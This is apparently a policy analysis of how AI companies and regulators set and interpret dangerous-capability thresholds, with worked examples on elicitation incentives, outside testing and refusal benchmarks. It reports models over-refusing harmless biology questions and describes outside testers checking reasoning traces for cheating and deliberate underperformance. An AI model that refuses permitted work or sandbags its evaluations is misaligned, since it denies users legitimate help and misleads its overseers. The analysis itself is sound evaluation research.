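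These protections also caused false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow more harmless requests. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. This resembles the adaptive policy of starting with a strict cutoff and relaxing it later, except that Anthropic adjusted the safeguard rather than the threshold.

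### A cyber threshold at one company but not the other

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 triggered a formal cyber threshold in OpenAI's policy. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be better at cyberattacks, since it had finished the simulated attack in The Last Ones more often, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. Anthropic's policy had four categories: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research.

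Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview, giving access only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. This was stricter than many formal thresholds would require.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main categories. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice. Anthropic did so in April, although its policy didn't require it to. A customer or regulator who looked only at which models had triggered a cyber threshold would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was the more dangerous of the two.

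### Sixteen employees

Anthropic found it hard to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer measure the full extent of its abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

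METR reviewed this argument in May 2026 and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Its main objection was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would therefore have given the most reassuring answer available. Under the expected-loss rule with fixed costs, a chance just under 50% is low enough to go without safeguards only if K is about 1 or less. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, which would be low enough for any K up to 99.

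METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives several other reasons:

- Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said so.
- The survey began by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
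- METR's own trials with programmers had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.
- Even if AI can't replace researchers, it could speed up AI progress dramatically by running all the experiments while humans choose the direction.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

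Anthropic's follow-up could have biased the result even without pressure on employees, and METR had no reason to think Anthropic applied much pressure. Some employees may have misread the question and answered too high or too low. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers were worrying, so it could correct only the answers that were too high.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Some of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

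### The rewritten thresholds

In March 2025, Anthropic divided its thresholds for AI research into two levels. A model reached the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the second if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic had removed the first level by April 2026. A model now reached the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

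Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new kinds of weapons. The policy in force since July 8, one week before the date to which the report's judgments apply, contains the following wording:

| Threshold | Earlier version | Version in force from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Replace all researchers at competitive cost, or cause a dramatic acceleration such as a doubling | Replace them at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace compared with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much |
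| New kinds of weapons | Moderately resourced groups could make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | A model could stand in for one of the few experts a well-resourced team would need, to make weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |

(The earlier version of the weapons row comes from the description of the threat in the February report.)

Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace, because research also needs computing power.

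The definition of new kinds of weapons became stricter by including weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, whereas the earlier description covered only much worse ones. It also became more lenient, because it counts only one route to such weapons, in which the model replaces a scarce expert. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes, such as a model helping many ordinary biologists search for a weapon by trial and error.

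The change mostly loosened the AI research threshold, since replacing an entire research staff is much harder than replacing an entry-level researcher. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards, which is roughly what the lower level did. Anthropic removed that level around the time it was becoming difficult to show that its models hadn't reached it, but we can't tell from the timing whether test results prompted the change.

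### Whether progress has doubled

The August report rated the risk from automated research as low and said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR was able to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

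METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 (by coincidence, the same number as in the Opus 4.5 uplift trial). METR suggested that describing the speedup as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

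METR also investigated the pace of progress, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If this is a 95% interval and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is a little under 40%. If each kind of mistake does a fixed amount of harm, that is enough to treat the threshold as crossed when K is above about 1.7. But the interval covers only the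 uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks.

The choice of baseline also affects the measured acceleration. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, but its threshold compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained period. If progress in that fastest period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a ratio of 2 becomes 1.7. However, looking only at released models can hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. He thinks the newer internal models rule this out.

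Even if progress has doubled, AI might not be the cause. METR judged that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. The threshold requires only that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. It doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be that progress has doubled.

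In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress, although the figure would be far above the threshold if it measured overall progress directly. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, labor would have to speed up four to nine times (the square of that increase). The required speedup grows as the easy discoveries run out, and Cotra's rough guess is that it is now about 10 times.

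Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also cites the company's filing to sell shares to the public, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says the redacted details could help other companies speed up. That is a legitimate concern if faster AI progress is itself the danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

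### When doubt led to stricter treatment

The decisions can be compared as follows:

| Model or activity | State of the evidence | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule out the lower biology threshold | Added ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, summer 2025 | No definitive evidence for High in biology | Treated both as High |
| Opus 4.5 | Uplift of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 | Didn't treat the threshold as crossed |
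| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong cyber results, but no cyber threshold | Restricted access |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | Judged below the higher biology threshold | Added protections for it anyway |
| AI research, July 2026 | Speedup just under 2 and plausibly above it | Judged the threshold not yet met |

When results were ambiguous, companies treated a model more strictly mainly if they already had suitable safeguards and could still release it. Anthropic and OpenAI could add classifiers to a model that may have crossed a biology threshold and still sell it. Anthropic's planned response to the higher biology threshold is also fairly easy to carry out, because it mostly extends existing protections to more uses.

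Anthropic recommends much more demanding safeguards for the AI research threshold. Developers who reach it should be able to protect their models against well-resourced attackers, including the insiders with the most privileged access. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, but doesn't promise to meet the full standard alone. A company in this position has more to lose by concluding that it has crossed the threshold.

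Cost can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks because of Astra. Both companies had concrete evidence in those cases, such as completed attacks or a security incident, whereas the evidence about AI research was a disputed ratio. There are too few cases to separate the effect of cost from that of clear evidence.

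A company can treat a more demanding threshold more leniently without being inconsistent. If the safeguards cost ten times as much and the danger is the same, K falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the company should require stronger evidence before acting. But Anthropic's higher thresholds are also meant to cover worse dangers. If the harm grows in proportion to the cost, K stays the same, and a chance of danger that justified safeguards for Opus 4 would also justify the more expensive ones.

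### Whether to reinterpret a threshold

Companies write thresholds before they know what the models will be like, so some thresholds will turn out to be wrong. For instance, a model might be able to do an entry-level researcher's tasks without speeding up AI progress much. Mowshowitz accepts that a company should be able to relax a rule when it has good evidence, because otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one.

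Rewriting a threshold can also make it easier to check. "Dramatic acceleration" could mean almost anything, but the July wording, "double the rate of progress", was specific enough for METR to compare it with Anthropic's own figures and question the company's conclusion. People still disagree about whether Anthropic has met the new threshold.

The case against rewriting a threshold is strongest when a model is already close to it, because the company then knows which definition would let it continue and may sincerely find the arguments for that definition more convincing. Mowshowitz says he takes these policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far.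 Still, he wants them to honor a threshold even when they believe crossing it shouldn't count, since companies agree on a response in advance to keep themselves from rationalizing later.

Suppose half of the models that cross a threshold are dangerous, and that leaving a dangerous model without necessary safeguards always causes ten times the loss of putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one (K = 10). Sometimes rewriting the threshold so that a model no longer crosses it then reduces the total loss only if the company exempts harmless models more than ten times as often as dangerous ones. If it exempts 30% of the harmless models, it must exempt fewer than 3% of the dangerous ones.

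That is a high standard for a company under pressure to release a model. It is easier to meet if the company made the change because of new evidence about the test, such as a large uplift trial, and would have made the same change after a reassuring result. The company can also judge its current models under both the old and new wording and publish both answers. Readers could then see whether a model is below the threshold because of what it can do or because the company moved the threshold.

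## What happens when the tested company runs the test

When a company tests its own model, it partly chooses the bias in the score, because it decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. It makes that decision knowing the cutoff and the consequences it would face for a high score.

### A game over elicitation

In this invented version of the running example, the regulator announces a cutoff and the company then decides how thoroughly to test. There is no noise, and a fully tested model scores its true ability. The company can get a lower score by testing less thoroughly, but each point it hides costs it 1 unit, because it learns less about its own product and someone may notice. Safeguards cost it 10 units, so it will hide up to 10 points to avoid them. The table shows what happens to a dangerous model with a true ability of 52:

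| Cutoff | Points to hide | What the company does | Score | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 2 | Hides them | Just under 50 | No |
| 46 | about 6 | Hides them | Just under 46 | No |
| 43 | about 9 | Hides them | Just under 43 | No |
| 41 | about 11 | Tests fully | 52 | Yes |

Lowering the cutoff from 50 to 43 leads the company to understate its model's ability by more, and the model still isn't restricted. The lower cutoff also makes tests of harmless models less accurate. A company whose model has an ability of 48 would test it fully under a cutoff of 50, but would hide 5 points under a cutoff of 43.

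A cutoff of 40 would catch every model above the danger limit of 50. But some companies test thoroughly whatever the cutoff, and their models would get needless safeguards at any ability between 40 and 50. The regulator can't tell from a score of 44 whether the company hid anything. Because a score may understate ability by anywhere from 0 to 10 points, the all-or-nothing minimax-regret rule gives a cutoff of 45 at K = 1, with a largest regret of 5, and a cutoff of 40.9 at K = 10, with a largest regret of 9.1. If the regulator could also dictate the elicitation, it could return the cutoff to 50 and reduce the regret to zero.

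Fixing the elicitation is therefore most useful when safeguards are expensive and companies differ in how many points they would hide to avoid them. If safeguards cost only 2 units, no company would hide more than 2 points, and the largest regret at K = 1 would be 1. If every company were sure to hide up to 10 points, the regulator could simply set the cutoff at 40.

A company can behave this way without meaning to deceive anyone, if its testers stop testing once they have a reassuring result. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the source of several 2025 criticisms described earlier, shows that company elicitation was sometimes very weak. But its examples were hand-picked, and haste could explain them just as well as incentives. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies test less thoroughly when the cutoff is stricter.

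### What a company gains by passing

Economists have studied a similar problem in drug approval, where the company knows more about its product than the regulator does and pays for the trial. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, starts from the company's decision to run a trial. A company that knows its drug is useless will pay for one only if

chance of approval × gain from approval > cost of the trial

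The regulator can deter all companies from running trials of useless drugs by keeping the chance of approving one below the cost of the trial divided by the gain from approval. For an average final-stage trial, this limit is about 15% ($119.2 million divided by $802 million). In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) calculates a limit of 2.7% for the top tenth of drugs, whose average sales are 5.5 times higher. The regulator therefore has to require stronger evidence when a company gains more by passing.

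*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) lets the regulator vary the reward as well. The regulator offers contracts that cap the company's profit, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. The central theorem is that a set of contracts gives the regulator the best worst-case result if and only if no company can expect to profit from a product it knows to be bad. This means each cap must equal the cost of the trial times an "e-value", a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is bad.

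In their example, a $10 million trial approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test is the same.

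An AI company that passes the test can release its model without extra safeguards. Suppose this is worth $100 million, and that a model is dangerous if it can finish The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in 10% of attempts. If the regulator asks for ten failed attempts at $85 each, a dangerous model passes 35% of the time. The company pays $850 for an expected gain of about $35 million, so the cost of the test wouldn't deter it. The regulator would have to ask for 90 failures in a row before the expected gain (about $7,620) fell below the cost ($7,650).

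A company might also run several versions of a test and report the one that looks safest. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, argues that the regulator should correct for this more when extra tests add less to the cost. If ten versions cost about as much as one, the regulator should demand stronger evidence from each, but if every version costs as much as the first, no correction is needed.

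The case for full deterrence is weaker for AI than for drugs in one respect, because only a few companies can build a leading AI model. Tetenov's rule guards against an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals, which is plausible for drugs, since anyone can propose a useless one. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, an earlier version of the theory, Tetenov (2014) shows that a regulator who expects some proposals to be good should accept somewhat weaker evidence. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) likewise look for a standard that balances wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections, taking into account how companies respond to it.

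In another respect, the AI case calls for more caution. Tetenov mostly assumes that a good product is worth at least as much to its maker as a bad one. But the abilities that make an AI model dangerous can also make it valuable, so the company with the most dangerous model may also gain the most from passing the test.

### When the test is biased as well as noisy

Both theories assume that the regulator knows how often a bad product would pass. Bates and colleagues state that their model includes no hidden actions by the company that affect the result, but weak elicitation is such an action. If the company stops each attempt on The Last Ones too early, a dangerous AI model could pass no matter how many failed attempts the regulator requires.

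In the running example, suppose testing costs 5% of what the company gains by passing, so the regulator wants a model at the danger limit to pass at most 5% of the time. If the noise is 3 points, it should exempt only models that score below 45.1. But if the company hides even 5 points, a model at the limit scores 45 on average and passes about half the time.

More runs make this worse. If the regulator averages nine runs and keeps the 5% standard, the cutoff rises to 48.4, and the company that hides 5 points passes more than 99.9% of the time. The regulator could lower the cutoff by the most a company could hide, but it would then face the elicitation game again. The regulator needs some control over how the company tests before it can rely on the ratio of cost to gain.

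### Reasons to find high scores

A company can also gain from a high score, since capable models attract customers and investors. If each point were worth 1 unit to the company in the elicitation game, the company would lose 2 units instead of 1 for each point it hid, and it would hide at most 5 points. But a company may be able to work hard on the benchmarks it advertises and less hard on tests of dangerous abilities. A regulator could require the company to put at least as much effort into the tests of dangerous abilities as into the benchmarks.

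Outside evaluators also have an incentive to find danger, because doing so brings them attention and may help them raise money. They don't always give in to it. METR twice agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, while criticizing the company's argument.

The evidence for pressure in the other direction is better. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators need a company's cooperation to get access to its future models, which may lead them to soften their findings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied a similar conflict in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were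 typically higher. The elicitation game predicts that scores will bunch just under the cutoff in the same way.

In the experiment, some factories no longer chose or directly paid their auditors. Those auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A Harvard Business School summary says audits were 80% more likely to give a falsely favorable picture when the factory chose and paid the auditor.

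This is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the tester. It applies only partly to AI, because an inspector can go back and measure a factory's emissions, but nobody can directly measure a model's real-world danger. A second tester can repeat the same tasks with better elicitation, which can reveal that the first test understated the model's abilities. But repeating the tasks can't show how far the tasks themselves overstate what people could do with the model.

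### Fixing the protocol

Companies often rely on private tests, and Anterola and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A shared procedure like the one in their cyber floor would help, and it would also leave the company fewer choices about how to run the test. Suppose fixing the token budget and tools removes 8 of the 10 points a company could hide. At K = 10, the cutoff then rises from 40.9 to 48.2, and the largest regret falls from 9.1 to 1.8.

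A fixed protocol can limit what testers find, especially if newer models make better use of large budgets. The regulator can avoid this by setting a minimum budget and requiring testers to continue until scores stop rising. It also has to decide which other choices to leave to the company. Tetenov lists as an open question whether a regulator should always discourage some trial designs when companies can choose their own.

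### Outside testers with deep access

An outside tester can check whether a low score reflects low ability. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading. This kind of access reduces how much an outside tester has to trust the company, but some trust is still needed because the company supplies the checklist answers.

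Outside testers sometimes get no better performance from a model than the company does. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they rarely have more than a few weeks, often have only days, and work with a fraction of the company's computing power. Companies sometimes change the model during the test or substitute a weaker version when their servers are overloaded.

A regulator should therefore not assume that the outside score is the right one. If weak elicitation is the main worry, the regulator would do better to use the highest score any competent tester obtains on the same tasks. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With noise of 3 points, the highest score from two equally good tests is on average 1.7 points too high, and the highest from five is 3.5 points too high. Repeating the best method and using the average of the new scores would remove this error.

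Deep access also creates risks. After the security incidents in outside tests in August 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Tighter rules could prevent accidents but make the tests somewhat less realistic.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that companies shouldn't choose and pay their own testers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* also considers payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, but it finds little evidence on which arrangement works best. A common fund would weaken the financial pressure on testers to please the companies, though testers would still need access to the models.

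### Publishing the methods

If a company publishes its methods, others can see whether a low score came from a small budget or missing tools. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says reports on advanced models increasingly need to disclose the system the testers used, its tools, the elicitation methods, the available resources and the checks on the results.

Many companies' policies fall well short of this. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of 12 companies. On how well they justify that their elicitation is comprehensive enough to match realistic attackers, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero. Outside checks scored lower:

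| Commitment | Result |
|---|---|
| Outsiders review or contribute to the test protocols | No company above 25% |
| Outsiders repeat the tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the rest lower |
| The company doesn't interfere with outside findings | All 12 at zero |

These scores measure what companies wrote in their policies, which may differ from what they do. AI Lab Watch complained in 2025 that OpenAI allowed its models only one attempt on AI research tasks, yet OpenAI later got the highest score for justifying its elicitation. So a good description of elicitation methods is weak evidence that a particular test was thorough.

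A company can also help by publishing how it interprets its results. Anthropic said of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test had become so easy that it could no longer rule out danger. AI Lab Watch noticed that Anthropic didn't repeat this warning for Claude 4. Readers could spot the omission only because Anthropic had published its earlier view.

### Penalties for scores that were too low

A regulator could recheck some tests and penalize a company whose score turns out to have been too low. Ignoring the cost of hiding points, this deters a company if

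chance of being caught × penalty ≥ cost of the safeguards it avoided

If the regulator catches one in five companies that skip safeguards, the penalty has to be at least five times the cost of the safeguards to deter them. A company that saves $100 million would have to face a penalty of at least $500 million. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety policy, and Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A fine of that size would do little to deter a company that could save $100 million, although bad publicity might deter it.

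The regulator can recheck some scores more often than others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a theoretical study of audits and penalties, varies the chance of an audit with what the company reports. In the elicitation game with a cutoff of 50, the regulator needs to recheck only scores between 40 and 50. A company with a dangerous model would have to hide more than 10 points to get below 40, which would cost more than the safeguards.

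A penalty can also punish honest companies, because people often find better ways to use a model after its release, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo. If any later increase in the score led to a fine, companies would have a reason to discourage further testing. A fairer rule would penalize a company only if a retest of the same version, with methods and budgets available at the time of the original test, gave a much higher score. The company would therefore have to keep a copy of that version and a record of how it ran the test.

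## The arguments for strict and for lenient cutoffs, and what the law requires

Even with honest testers and a fixed protocol, a regulator still has to choose between a strict cutoff and a lenient one. Some arguments about this choice concern the cost of each error, and therefore K. Others concern how wrong the test could be. The two kinds can move the cutoff by very different amounts. In the running example, where the danger limit is 50 and the test could be off by 10 points either way, the all-or-nothing minimax-regret rule gives these cutoffs:

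| Change | Cutoff if K starts at 1 | Cutoff if K starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 41.8 |
| K doubles | 46.7 | 41.0 |
| K halves | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Test could understate ability by 15 points | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| Test could overstate ability by 20 points | 55 | 42.7 |

If K is 10, doubling or halving it moves the cutoff by at most 1.5 points, while learning that the test could understate ability by five more points lowers the cutoff by 4.5 points.

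### Arguments for a strict cutoff

The usual argument for a strict cutoff is that the worst harms are catastrophic and irreversible. Koessler and colleagues, among others, make this argument and want larger safety margins for such harms. It is an argument for a larger K. One reply is that false alarms can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a drug that a model could have helped develop. Another is that severity has a limited effect on the cutoff, which stays above 40 in the example however large K becomes.

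According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the cost of safeguards matters mainly in that range.

Barnett and Thiergart's claim that tests give only a lower bound on ability is also an argument for a strict cutoff. It is a reason for the regulator to raise its upper bound on how much a test could understate ability. But the claim applies only to tasks like those in the test, so the regulator should not change its bound on how much a test could overstate ability.

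If a score has to stay valid for months, improvement after release also increases how much it may understate the model's ability. A company can reply that it will retest the model and add safeguards when necessary, which is reasonable unless it has published the weights. However, safeguards can also get weaker. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which repeatedly tests leading models on the same biology questions, found that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of risky questions in early October 2026 and about 80% a month later. The drop in refusals affects neither K nor the bias, but it means that a regulator has to keep checking the safeguards as well as the model's ability.

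Some people want a strict cutoff because governments respond slowly. Lee and co-authors at RAND, who proposed the "if-then" responses, write that no mechanism yet ties safeguards to specific advances in biological AI tools. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over their hacking abilities.

Slowness raises K only if the government takes longer to impose safeguards than to lift them, because a missed danger then lasts longer than a false alarm. If it is equally slow at both, K stays the same. A slow regulator does need to start preparing earlier, but it can use an alert threshold like Google's to do so. However, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification of AI, recommends competing private verifiers instead of fixed rules because AI "moves faster than any law can keep up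 with," as he says in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

### Arguments for a lenient cutoff

The main argument for leniency is that safeguards block useful work. A model that can find flaws in software can help people fix them, and most of a model's biological knowledge is useful for medicine. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) argues that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge needs restricting. Losing these benefits makes a false alarm more harmful, which lowers K. In cybersecurity, K may be lower still, because defenders who use a model also reduce the harm from attackers who use it.

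A company can avoid much of this loss by giving trusted users more access. Marshall and colleagues propose that models refuse the most dangerous questions from nearly everyone, answer dual-use ones only for verified researchers, and answer everything else. If this works, K stays high. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that trusted access can materially change a model's biological risk, and that evaluations have covered it less consistently than ordinary releases.

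Scientists already complain about refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described the daily experience of using AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". BioTIER, a question set SecureBio uses, gives a better idea of how common the problem is than one complaint can. It has 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer.

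In July 2026, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reported results for 52 models. Almost all of them answered nearly every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. Refusals of risky questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Later results for Claude Opus 5.5 were much worse on harmless questions:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Risky questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
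|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 5 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | early October | 88.5% | about 97% |
| Grok 4.7 | early November | about 80% | about 99% |

Ordinary biologists are probably refused less often than these figures suggest, because SecureBio deliberately included harmless questions close to dangerous topics, and those accounted for most of the mistaken refusals in July. Still, a model that refuses 63% of these questions is a serious obstacle for people who work close to those topics, such as vaccine researchers.

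Within a week, Opus 5.5 was refusing fewer harmless questions without refusing noticeably fewer risky ones. Earlier in the year, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of risky questions to refusing 74%, while its refusals of harmless ones did not change. The number of mistaken refusals therefore depends on how well a company builds its safeguards, and a company can often reduce it without moving the cutoff.

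More precise safeguards are also a reason for a slightly stricter cutoff, because they make a false alarm less harmful. If that harm is proportional to the share of harmless questions refused, the improvement in Opus 5.5 would raise K from 10 to about 14.5 and lower the cutoff from 41.8 to 41.3. If K started at 1, the cutoff would fall from 50 to 48.2.

False alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings, as Gekker and colleagues argue. This lowers K as well. Suppose a missed danger does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, but each false alarm makes people 5 percentage points more likely to ignore a later real warning. That adds 0.5 to the harm from the false alarm, and K falls from 10 to 6.7. The 5-point figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI. A company can probably reduce the effect by saying openly that it is acting as a precaution, as OpenAI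 did with ChatGPT agent. Missed dangers also damage trust in the tests.

Strict companies may lose users to less careful ones. SecureBio found that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the risky questions, and it estimates that the most capable closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. It concludes that the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are freely available. On this argument, safeguards prevent less harm, so K is lower. Suppose safeguards would prevent 11 units of harm and remove 1 unit of benefit. Missing a danger then causes a net loss of 10 units, and K is 10. If half of the attackers can switch to a model that works equally well, the safeguards prevent only 5.5 units of harm and K falls to 4.5.

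Four months can still be valuable if defenders use the time to fix flaws that a new model can find. A shared minimum standard would also weaken the argument, at least among the companies that follow it. The argument doesn't affect whether a model has crossed OpenAI's biology threshold, because OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, not with what competitors offer now.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, has argued that tests of dangerous abilities should be harder. Many existing ones are most useful as rule-out tests, meaning that a model that fails them lacks the dangerous ability. Passing is weak evidence of danger, because a model can pass an easy test and still be far from dangerous. An easy test could therefore overstate ability by a lot, which affects the bounds. If the possible overstatement is 20 points, the cutoff rises from 50 to 55 at K =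 1 but only from 41.8 to 42.7 at K = 10.

An easy test is still worth running first because it is cheap, and a model that fails it even after thorough elicitation may need no further testing. But a regulator who has only easy tests must eventually either restrict models that may be harmless or ignore the results. Harder tests would help, but they cost more, and a model that fails one could still be dangerous.

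### Expected harm as a common measure

Most of these arguments need some estimate of how much harm a model would cause. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack as

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They then subtract the expected harm without AI and add up the differences. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for an expected harm of $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, expected harm is $180 million, so AI adds $80 million.

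The formula puts differently defined thresholds on one scale. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm. The formula can also give a value for K if someone estimates what safeguards would prevent and what they would cost.

Their July 2026 estimate of the added harm from cyberattacks if the public had access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, about $68 billion a year, leaves out AI's help to defenders. They therefore recalculated it on the assumption that defensive AI offsets part of the harm from commodity attacks such as phishing:

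| Share of commodity harm offset | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

All four figures are far above the $1 billion reference, which comes from California law. But the comparison is loose, because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up the damage from a year of mostly small crimes. A thousand frauds of $1 million each would reach $1 billion without any of them being a catastrophe.

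The estimate also scales with the assumed harm from cybercrime without AI. Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, the added harm would be $13.6 billion, or $6.1 billion with the largest offset. Starting instead from the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 would give about $2.3 billion and $1.0 billion, though they consider reported losses much too low as a measure of global harm.

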